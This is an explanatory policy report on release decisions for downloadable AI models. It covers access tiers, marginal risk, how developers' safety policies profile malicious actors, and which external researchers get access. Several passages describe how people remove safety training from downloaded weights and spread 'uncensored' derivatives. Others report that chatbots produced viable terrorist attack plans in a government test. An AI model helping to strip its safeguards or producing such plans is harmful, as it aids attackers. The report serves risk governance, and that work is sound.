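# Malicious actors and external researchers in release decisions for downloadable AI models

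## What changes when anyone can download a model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights the public can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns during training, billions of them in a large model. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model over the internet, or it can post the weights as a file. Anyone with the file can run the model without the developer's help, examine its workings and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reserves the term "open source" for open-weight models whose other essential parts, such as code, training data and documentation, are also public, under terms that leave people free to use, study, modify and share them.

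Most arguments about whether to make a model downloadable involve two groups of people, both of whom would get the same file. External researchers work outside the developer and want to study, test or build on the model for a legitimate purpose. Malicious actors want to use it to cause serious harm.

What people can do with a downloaded model depends largely on fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a finished model behaves. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters that check what users type and what the model returns. The refusal training and the filters are the model's safeguards. Even on a developer's own servers, users sometimes get around them with their prompts. Once the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards altogether, and doing so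 is easier than getting around them on a closed model, according to *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 study by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration.

### From fully closed to fully open

Developers have many options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels. A fully closed system, such as Google's Imagen when it was announced, stays inside the company. In a staged release, the developer opens the system step by step, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 over nine months in 2019. At the next two levels, people use the model remotely, either by typing into a website or app or by having their software call the model through an application programming interface (API). Both can be called "hosted access", since the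 model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and close accounts. With a downloadable system, users get the model itself. With a fully open one, they also get all the other components, including the training data.

Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice, in which a developer offers hosted or downloadable access either to everyone or only to selected people. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, builds on Solaiman's gradient and splits downloads into two kinds. Gated downloads require users to register or apply first, while non-gated downloads are open to anyone, with no application, payment or terms of use. Brammer rated seven levels of access against six kinds of risk, drawing on interviews, a survey and a working group of AI developers and researchers. The ratings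 for malicious use are as follows.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Risk of malicious use |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Low |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical description | Low |
| 2. Query API | The model's outputs | Low-medium |
| 3. Modular API | Outputs and some insight into components | Medium |
| 4. Gated download | The model, after registering or applying | Medium-high |
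| 5. Non-gated download | The model, with nothing asked | Medium-high |
| 6. Fully open | The model and every other component | High |

Brammer rates this risk the same for gated and non-gated downloads because an actor who has the model on a private machine needs much less money and expertise to repurpose it. A gate may let the developer know who took a copy, but it does little to stop that copy from spreading. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023 about a week after the company began taking researchers' applications. Gating does lower another risk in the matrix, a "race to the bottom" in which rival developers cut corners to keep up. Brammer rates that risk medium-high for gated downloads and high for non-gated ones, because a gate can keep a model from competitors.

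These ratings are the judgement of a group of experts in 2023, not a count of incidents. The step from level 5 to level 6 also looks doubtful for present-day models. Brammer's downloadable levels include releases that hold back important components, sometimes even the weights. The argument for the "high" rating is that people can fine-tune a fully open model as they please, but anyone with the weights can do that, whether or not the training data is public. Brammer's own evidence is an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2, which Meta released with restrictions on its use. A non-gated download that includes the weights should therefore probably be rated closer to "high" than it is in the matrix.

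### Five properties of open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: broader access, greater customisability, local use, no way to withdraw access, and no way to monitor use. It traces both the benefits and the risks of open models to these properties.

Broader access lets people use models they could never have built. NTIA says these people include universities, non-profits and individuals who want to do safety research, as well as people who would otherwise lack the means to use advanced AI for weapons.

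Someone who can download a model may still be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, which is whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, which is whether a given person has the hardware, money, skill and documentation to use it. By its early 2025 estimates, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, even for a version stored at reduced numerical precision. Those chips cost about $200,000, not counting servers, and the chips for DeepSeek v3 cost about $256,000.

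Such costs do keep people out, but according to their budget rather than their intent. A poorly funded university group may fail where a well-funded criminal group succeeds. Users can also reduce the cost by renting computing power instead of buying it, and small versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model run on a personal computer. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept that for the largest models the risk of harmful modification comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But they add that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, known as a derivative. People with few resources can then download the derivative and run it directly.

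The second property, customisability, lets users adapt a model to purposes its developer never considered. In NTIA's example, a company that builds an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health content that the maker of a general-purpose model might not think of. A malicious actor can use the same freedom to remove safeguards. This is awkward for any release policy because researchers sometimes need safeguards removed too. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that used models without safety filters to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed the outputs the study needed. The absence of safeguards on someone's copy is therefore poor evidence of their intent.

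Running a model locally matters most when data is sensitive. A hospital or bank can use an open-weight model on its own hardware without sending records to the developer. A malicious actor gets the same confidentiality for requests that a hosting company might have blocked or reported.

A developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. This helps science, because a second team can check the first team's results years later on the same version. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and other researchers then cannot repeat experiments that depended on them. But malicious actors can keep their copies too. The developer can ask the sites that distribute the weights to take them down, which stops new downloads there, but anyone who already has a copy can still use it and pass it on. Flaws are also harder to fix once a model has been downloaded.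 A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once. A fix for an open-weight model works only if the people running it choose to adopt it, as Tse and colleagues note, and someone exploiting the flaw has no reason to do so.

The last property, the inability to monitor, depends on where people run the model. Kapoor and colleagues list private machines, general cloud services and companies that specialise in hosting models. By default the developer sees none of this activity, although a specialised host knows which model it is running and could help the developer moderate use. Researchers gain some privacy because the company whose product they are criticising has no log of their tests. Malicious actors gain more, because the developer can't notice a pattern of repeated abuse or trace it to an account.

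When a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can read every request but still has to work out whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of searching software for vulnerabilities, which defenders do to fix them and attackers do to exploit them. Hosting does let the developer watch use, tighten its filters, close an account or shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at public release of the weights because the developer can do none of these things afterward.

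### Marginal risk

Malicious actors already have other tools, so the harm they could do with a model overstates the harm its release would add. Marginal risk is the risk a release creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. For example, if a newly released model can explain a point of biology that would interest someone planning an attack, but Wikipedia has the same explanation, the release adds very little risk, even if the model's answer looks alarming.

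Kapoor and colleagues turn this idea into a six-step assessment. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, sets out the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could counter the addition, and states the remaining assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They stress that the incomplete studies are not necessarily wrong, but are insufficient by themselves to show that open models had increased the risk. In early 2024 they provisionally judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

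The cybersecurity finding is old and based on models much weaker than today's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models several months behind the best proprietary ones. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured narrower gaps than the 6 to 10 months it had found in 2025. It cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in frontier models' capabilities.

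A downloadable model released shortly after a closed model with the same capabilities can still add risk, because the closed model comes with monitoring and with safeguards that its users cannot simply delete. A fair comparison therefore has to consider how well those protections work. Tse and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each acceptable compared with the one before, can add up to a large increase in total risk. A low marginal risk also does not by itself justify a release, because the six steps provide no way to weigh it against the benefits.

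### The release decision

Solaiman observed in 2023 that the organisations building generative systems largely decided how to release them, and that no standards body defined a responsible release. Zhang describes much the same situation in 2026. Government bodies have recognised that restricting the release of weights is among the strongest safeguards, but no clear mechanism exists for triggering such a restriction. According to the Singapore Consensus, releasing some models' weights might enable acute misuse, while keeping other models closed might hold back open science or concentrate power.

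Developers have options between fully open and fully closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. Tse and colleagues define three zones. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even allowing for maliciously altered versions, the developer releases the weights in full. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, the developer restricts the release or proceeds in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. Timing matters because a developer that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but cannot undo their publication.

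With hosted access or a gated download, a developer can ask people for something, if only an email address or agreement to a set of terms. A non-gated download gives the developer no such opportunity. Tse and colleagues list four types of actor who might misuse a model, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's own, and observe that open release reaches all of them at once, with "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". A developer can still publish a policy that welcomes external researchers and forbids malicious actors, but it cannot treat the two groups differently at the point of download.

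## Whom do release policies mean by "malicious actor"?

A developer that cannot choose who downloads its model still has to consider who might misuse it. Safety tests measure what a particular kind of person could do with the model's help, and an amateur might learn a great deal from a model that offers an expert nothing new. Companies usually describe these people in a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published such a policy by April 2026 and extracted every description of a malicious actor. The survey covered misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

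### Twelve policies

The extracts below show how much the wording varies.

| Developer | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge |
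| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people (STEM education) and experts (PhD level) | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | None |
| Meta | From "low and moderate skill actors" to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | Work that would take expert teams a month or more |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors, experts, terrorists | "unilateral actors", "professional hackers" |
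| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience; "a determined actor" | "a determined actor" |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia, xAI | None | None |

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the most specific description of a malicious actor. It states a skill level, a period and a budget, so an evaluator could in principle recruit a computer science student, supply the computing power and see what the student can do in three months. Magic's wording on CBRN weapons covers both experts and non-experts.

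Meta's policy, dated April 2026, distinguishes small cells of people with low or moderate skill from groups with extensive resources. Meta also says it will consider money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratory access. The passages in Zhang's survey give no figures for these, so a reader cannot tell how much money makes a group "well-resourced", or where low skill ends and moderate skill begins.

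At OpenAI, a release can depend on what "novice" means. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it by giving "novice" actors meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which could mean a biology graduate or someone who took one introductory course. The graduate needs less help, so a model might cross the threshold for graduates well before it did for people with only one course.

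The framework still governs decisions about new models. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High, in its upcoming model Astra.

Vague wording also makes results hard to compare. Two developers could each report that their model gives little help with biological weapons, even though one tested it with undergraduates and the other with virologists. Estimates of marginal risk have the same problem, because what a model adds depends on what its user could already do. As Zhang points out, without a shared baseline, each developer measures that addition from a different starting point.

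Anthropic was clearer about which actor it meant in February 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. State programmes already employ specialists, so the statement does not show how much the model would help an amateur.

Most of the developers that describe malicious actors in any detail are known for closed models. According to Zhang, major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published no such descriptions, although they have the least control over a model after release. The division is not complete, since Meta and OpenAI have both released weights. A company without a published policy may still have analyzed the risk, because the survey covered only what developers had made public, but outsiders cannot check assumptions that a company has not published.

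Z.ai, which releases its models' weights, has since published a framework with Concordia AI (Tse et al., November 2026) that describes four types of actor who might misuse an open-weight model. It gives no budgets, group sizes or levels of education for these actors, so it is less precise than Magic's one sentence about cyberattackers. But unlike most policies in the survey, it starts from the fact that an attacker can alter the model.

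### A profile with six attributes

Zhang proposes replacing labels such as "novice" with a profile of six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The last column of the table shows one of the two worked examples, a radicalised microbiology researcher who acts alone and has access to a shared university laboratory.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
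| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Writes prompts; runs own copy of a model; builds systems around models; alters weights; makes breakthroughs | Runs own copy |
| Prior domain knowledge (expertise without AI's help) | Uninformed; aware; educated; skilled; authoritative | Educated |
| Organisational capacity | Up to 4 people; about 4–12; 12–30; 30–100; 100 or more | Up to 4 people |
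| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted access, as at a university; own facilities; large-scale facilities | Restricted access |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; to $50,000; to $1 million; to $10 million; above | Under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | Under a day; to a week; to a month; to six months; longer | One to six months |

Zhang based some of these tiers on records of past attacks. For funding, Zhang drew on a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. In the same prices, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Evidence for the top tier is thin, and Zhang calls it preliminary.

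The time tiers combine two kinds of record that measure different things. For physical attacks, they use preparation times from 272 cases in a database of terrorism in the United States. For cyberattacks, they use the security firm Mandiant's data on how long intruders stayed in a system before anyone noticed, with a median of 14 days in 2025. The Mandiant figure probably understates how long cyberattackers work on an operation, because preparation before a break-in leaves few traces. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and uses both records as rough guides.

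The researcher's profile changes how a test should be designed. Many tests of biological risk involve asking a model factual questions or giving it to beginners. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, novices with AI models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. This is weak evidence of how much a model would help someone with graduate training in microbiology, who already has much of the knowledge the novices lacked. Such a person would more likely use the model to plan work and solve practical problems. Zhang therefore suggests testing planning tasks, with doctoral or postdoctoral scientists as participants.

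Evaluators can also give participants the steps the researcher would already know, so that failing one of them does not hide how much the model helps with later steps. The test equipment should match what is available in a shared university laboratory. Because the researcher has months, the test should run over several sessions and give participants time to get used to the tools.

Even a fully automated test depends on assumptions about an attacker's money and time. Evaluators often let a model attempt a task several times and count a success if any attempt works. If they allow a hundred attempts instead of five, they are assuming a more patient or better-funded attacker. AISI found that models succeeded at cyber tasks more often when they could process more text, which costs more. A test on a small budget can therefore underestimate what a wealthy group would achieve.

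Zhang's other example is a criminal group of five people with moderate funds, good AI skills and less than a week to spend on each operation. Its members know little about their targets, so for this group it makes sense to test whether the model fills gaps in knowledge. A policy might describe both the researcher and the group as "moderately capable", but a test designed for one would not measure the help the other needs.

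The profiles can be hard to apply. Zhang places the researcher in the second tier of technical sophistication, for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer apps, which fits the first tier better. For a downloadable model, the difference between these tiers is whether a person can use the file. Similarly, the gang's skills are "intermediate" in the description but "advanced" in the profile. Zhang checked the taxonomy against published criteria for a good classification, but those checks did not include asking several people to score the same actor independently. Without that test, two companies could fill in all six attributes and still disagree about whom they had described.

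Even so, six explicit choices are easier to dispute than the word "novice". Zhang wants developers to include complete profiles in their safety policies and to explain, with each new model, how their tests match those profiles. An outside auditor could check the profiles and explanations and enter the results in a public register. Companies could still worry about different people, but readers could see where the companies differed.

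### Stealing a model and downloading one

An older scale grades attackers by the operations they can mount. RAND, a US research organisation, devised it in 2024 for a report on protecting model weights from theft. Zhang summarises its five tiers as amateur attempts; opportunistic efforts by professionals; cybercrime syndicates and insiders; standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions; and those institutions' top-priority operations. RAND also described the resources attackers have at these tiers. The second, for example, covers one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

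The scale describes who could steal a model, which is irrelevant for an open-weight release. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources, and that such people are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of RAND's third tier. This is a fair argument for a closed model, but it fails once the developer publishes the weights, because even an amateur can then download them.

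The four types in Tse and colleagues' framework start from the point at which everyone has the file. They differ in what people can do with it:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone. They rely on existing software and on methods that others have published for getting around safeguards.
- Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine with publicly available tools.
- Professional teams can retrain a model fully and build larger systems around it.
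- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the developer's own team.

This scale covers computing skill and resources but leaves out knowledge of biology, access to a laboratory and the time someone is willing to spend. Zhang's microbiologist would count as an ordinary user, or at most slightly above one, alongside people who could do nothing dangerous with the same answers. The framework's types therefore help predict who will alter a model but are much less useful for predicting who could turn its output into a weapon.

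### How derivatives spread capability

Those two abilities need not belong to the same person. A professional team has to make and publish a derivative without safeguards only once, and ordinary users can then run it too. For this reason, Tse and colleagues consider the interaction between their four types more important than any one of them.

Zhang estimates that a dedicated computer cluster for fine-tuning open-weight models costs between $50,000 and $1 million to buy, which is more than the total cost of nearly all the European plots. This suggests that most groups like those behind the plots could not afford to fine-tune a model if they had to buy a cluster, but they can avoid that expense by using a derivative.

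Running an altered model also takes little skill. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that ready-made software lets people with no technical training start an "uncensored" model in minutes. Some online services run such models for their customers, promise to keep no logs and advertise how rarely the models refuse a request. Because customers do not need their own machines, hardware costs offer less protection than they otherwise might. The largest models are still expensive to run, so derivatives of smaller ones probably spread more widely.

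People who publish a derivative may intend no harm. They may be researchers who need a model without safeguards for their work, or hobbyists who dislike refusals. But a malicious actor who downloads their copy gains as much from it as from one made by another malicious actor.

For a release policy, technical skill with AI models works differently from Zhang's other five attributes, because after a release an attacker can borrow that skill by downloading a version that someone else has altered. The download does not provide a laboratory, a reliable team or months of free time. A developer that tests an open-weight model against the microbiologist should therefore assume that an expert has altered the model, even though the microbiologist could not, and keep the other five attributes as they are. This is one reason to test the most dangerous version that others could make, and to set lower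 danger thresholds than for closed models.

### Who has misused open-weight models so far?

There is too little public evidence to show which of these profiles is most common. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has treated malicious actors' access to AI as a security problem for more than a year. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) launched a project to map how malicious actors, especially those outside governments, could obtain AI. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) warned of growing risks from the spread of open-source AI among such actors and examined why policy has not kept pace.

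AIM Research's *Open Source AI Is Giving Rise To National Security Nightmares* relays a Reuters report that researchers with ties to China's military used Meta's Llama in 2024 to build ChatBIT, a tool for collecting intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's policy forbade military and espionage uses, but Meta could do little to enforce it. Whether these researchers were "malicious" depends on who is judging. They broke Meta's terms, but a defence laboratory in a country Meta regarded as friendly might have done similar work without anyone calling it misuse.

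Reports about terrorists more often concern hosted models. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that an Al Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Juelich also cites a November 2026 test by the US Government Accountability Office in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. Malicious actors can evidently get some help from AI without downloadable weights.

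Developers cannot monitor models on private machines, so misuse there is less likely to be recorded, and the recorded cases cannot establish that malicious actors prefer hosted models. Evidence on the overall scale of misuse is also limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the debate after the White House's October 2023 order on AI and listed scams, disinformation, sexual deepfakes and support for cyberattacks among the likely misuses of open models. It left the extent of that misuse to further research.

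The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine testable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

### Ability and intent

The three scales measure what people can do, not whether they want to cause harm. Zhang's describes "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries", RAND's describes the operations that a group can mount, and Tse and colleagues' describes the changes that people can make to a model. Zhang calls the microbiologist radicalised and ideologically committed, but no attribute in the profile records either fact. The rest of the profile describes a graduate student with a shared laboratory, little money and several months for a project. That description also fits many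 people at universities, including some who study how to prevent epidemics.

A virologist with expertise, patience and a well-equipped laboratory would rank high on a list of dangerous users, but the same qualities make the virologist well suited to examine whether a model's biological knowledge is dangerous. Bajema and Zarka draw the same distinction between being able to build a weapon and intending to build one in *Revolution or Evolution?*, a paper on AI and weapons of mass destruction for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

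Cybersecurity specialists can partly get around this problem because their standard tools, such as the ATT&CK knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, classify attackers by what they did in real incidents. Breaking into a hospital's network, for example, is fair evidence of intent. A developer about to publish a model's weights has no such conduct to examine, because nobody outside has used the model yet.

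A defender of the ability scales could reply that a test before release doesn't need to account for intent. The test measures what a person with certain skills and resources could do with the model, which is the same whatever that person intends. Trials with human participants depend on this, since harmless volunteers stand in for dangerous people. On this view, the developer measures how much the model helps capable people and assumes that at least a few of them mean harm.

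The reply is mostly right about testing. Motive affects how hard people try, so a volunteer with a free afternoon may give up where a committed attacker would continue. But evaluators can allow for that by giving participants more time, money and encouragement, and Zhang's time horizon already covers part of the difference.

The reply works less well for the decision that follows the test. A simplified formula for the harm a release adds through one type of user is

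added harm = N × q × Δp × H

where N is the number of people of that type who obtain the model, q is the share who would attempt an attack, Δp is how much the model raises each attempt's chance of success, and H is the harm from a successful attack. The test estimates only Δp. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 people fit the profile and that the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. If one person in a million would try, the expected number of extra successful attacks is 0.001. If one in 10,000 would try, it is 0.1, a hundred times as many, although the test gave the same result. The model could also raise q, because an easier attack may tempt more people.

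A model that helps a hostile virologist plan experiments will probably also help virologists who are not hostile, and they make up nearly all of the field. A large measured gain therefore suggests both greater risk and greater benefit, but the test does not show how many virologists are hostile.

For some harms, a developer may reasonably ignore q. If one successful attack could start a pandemic, H is so large that even a handful of hostile experts might justify withholding the weights. OpenAI's High threshold ignores q in this way, because it depends on what a novice could do and not on how many novices would try. Under such a rule, ability is enough to settle the decision, but legitimate virologists lose access to the weights along with everyone else. For scams or routine hacking, where each attack does less damage and many more people are willing to try, the number of willing attackers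 matters much more, and a test of ability does not measure it.

Among the descriptions in Zhang's survey, one from Anthropic comes closest to separating the two virologists. It refers to strong and plausible actors "not bound by a credible governance regime". The quoted phrase is about whether someone answers to an institution with rules, not about skill or motive. Outsiders can check this, for example by finding out whether a virologist's laboratory has a safety committee, whereas they cannot inspect the virologist's intentions.

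## Who counts as an external researcher?

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, defines an external researcher as anyone who does research outside a developer, either on a not-for-profit basis or for a recognised public interest mission. Someone still has to decide who meets such a definition. Existing rules are based on a person's employer, the stated purpose of the work, the person's conduct, or approval by a public authority. Most start from facts that outsiders can check, such as where a virologist works. Any of these rules can exclude a genuine researcher or admit someone dangerous. Excluding researchers does more harm if they cannot do the same work without the model's weights.

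### What researchers do with the weights

Many studies need only a model's answers, which hosted access provides. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains why people who test models for dangerous flaws often need more. They look at the scores a model gives to each possible next word, compare a model before and after its safety training, and return to exactly the same version months later. When a request to a hosted model fails, they may not know whether a filter caught the question, the model refused it, or the website cut off the answer.

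Harrington and Vermeulen found similar gaps at six developers of closed models in 2024. Many let outsiders fine-tune a model through an API, but researchers often could not get the version from before safety training or study the filters separately. Most developers also did not make clear enough which version of a model was running.

People who download a model do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Longpre and colleagues observed that independent testing was concentrated on OpenAI's models, which were capable and widely used, and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could test on their own machines without risking an account suspension. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. More recently, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026)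 that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured how common open-weight models have become in science. Dunivin selected 157,446 articles from a set of 21 million full-text articles. The selected articles were published between January 2023 and June 2026, and their authors had used a language model as a research tool or studied one. Automated classifiers separated use from mere mention with about 89% accuracy, and removed statements that a chatbot had helped with tasks such as writing. Dunivin separated papers that used one family of models, which are more often applied work, from papers that used several, which are more often research on AI itself. The table shows the share of papers in each group that used each model family in the first half of 2026.

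| Model family | Papers using one family | Papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| GPT (OpenAI, closed) | 44.2% | 64.6% |

Across both groups, 32,388 of 45,125 papers (72%) used at least one open-weight family. Among single-family papers with a known country of affiliation, the open-weight share rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too low, because most of that year's papers that used Qwen lacked affiliation data.

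These figures measure how much researchers use open-weight models, which does not establish that they depend on them. Dunivin counted by model family, so a paper that used Qwen through a hosted service counts as open-weight use. The study also could not identify researchers' motives. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single model family, and Dunivin attributes the recent growth to the arrival of good Chinese models rather than a general turn toward open science. A sociologist who used Llama to sort survey answers could probably have used a closed model. The study does not show how many papers did work that a closed model would not allow, such as comparing a model before and after safety training. Still, a narrow definition of "researcher" would affect a large amount of ordinary scientific work.

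### Affiliation

In May 2022, Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to applicants with certain professional affiliations. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) listed the eligible groups as academic researchers; people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia; and industry research laboratories. The smaller versions, which then went up to 30 billion parameters, required no application.

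The request form for the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, is one example of an affiliation check. Applicants enter their name and country, an organisational email address, and the name and website of a non-commercial organisation. They can give a LinkedIn page if the organisation has no website. According to a guide from Boston University, they also answer a question about whether they will share the weights with colleagues. Google decides at its sole discretion, aims to reply within two or three business days, and puts a unique identifier in each copy of the weights. Successful applicants receive a download link by email.

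Google can learn from these answers that an organisation exists and that the applicant can probably read email there, but it learns nothing about the planned research. The key terms on the form forbid commercial use, sharing outside the organisation, and training a competing model on the results, so the check seems to protect Google's business more than it guards against misuse.

An independent researcher has no organisation to enter on such a form. A doctoral student who graduates and continues the same project at home loses eligibility. People at little-known institutions may meet the written rule and still be rejected when a company chooses among applicants. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among evaluators that knowing OpenAI's employees helped people get into its programmes, while applicants without connections might hear nothing. They base this on informal discussions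 among themselves and their colleagues, which they describe as an imperfect sample.

Zhang's radicalised microbiologist, by contrast, would easily pass a check for a university email address, because the university that provides the shared laboratory would also provide the address. An approved applicant can also share the file with others, and Meta's LLaMA leaked even though researchers had to apply for access.

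A developer can ask for more than an address. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions a less restricted version of the company's hosted services. The institutions must have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their safety and governance before granting access. This comes closer to checking whether a scientist answers to an institution with rules, but it excludes every scientist whose institution is not a customer.

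### Stated purpose

Some licences sort people by what they plan to do with a model, most often by allowing only non-commercial use. Meta released OPT-175B under a non-commercial licence, partly to "prevent misuse".

But commercial use is not the same as harmful use, since a start-up may develop a vaccine to make money and a terrorist may have no commercial aim. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover a model that interprets DNA sequences, make the weights available only for non-commercial use by or for non-commercial organisations, including universities, news organisations and government bodies. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* for the open version of ESM-3, a protein model, excludes universities, non-profits, research institutes and government bodies from its definition of "commercial entity". A state weapons laboratory is a government body, so it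 would count as non-commercial under both documents, while the vaccine start-up would not. Other clauses may forbid weapons work, but then those clauses provide the protection and the research-only rule adds little.

A non-commercial rule works better for its original purpose, preventing commercial use, than for stopping attackers. A company that breaks the rule usually has a product to sell, which the developer can use as evidence. Someone planning an attack leaves no comparable evidence until much later.

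The rule also depends on honesty, because a person with something to hide can accept the same terms that may lead a scientist at a small company to give up. The AlphaGenome terms cover people who work for or on behalf of a non-commercial organisation, so an independent researcher may not qualify even if the work is unpaid and its purpose is scientific. A user's purpose can also change after the download, as when an academic starts a company.

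### Conduct

Computer security faced this problem before AI developers did, because a researcher who looks for a way into a system does much of what an intruder does. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* sets out the conditions. The person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to improve security. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the owner has not acted in good faith, even if they call it research.

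A person can meet these conditions without a degree or an employer. The word "solely" still makes purpose relevant, but a prosecutor has to infer the purpose from what the person did with the access and the findings. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that companies can still bring civil lawsuits. For a downloaded model, the policy matters mainly as a definition, since people who test a model on their own machines are not breaking into anyone else's.

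Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar protection for AI research in March 2024, extending the idea of good faith from security flaws to any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. They asked companies to promise not to sue people who follow agreed rules (a legal safe harbour) and not to penalise their accounts (a technical safe harbour). The rules include reporting vulnerabilities promptly, keeping the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and not harming users or misusing their data.

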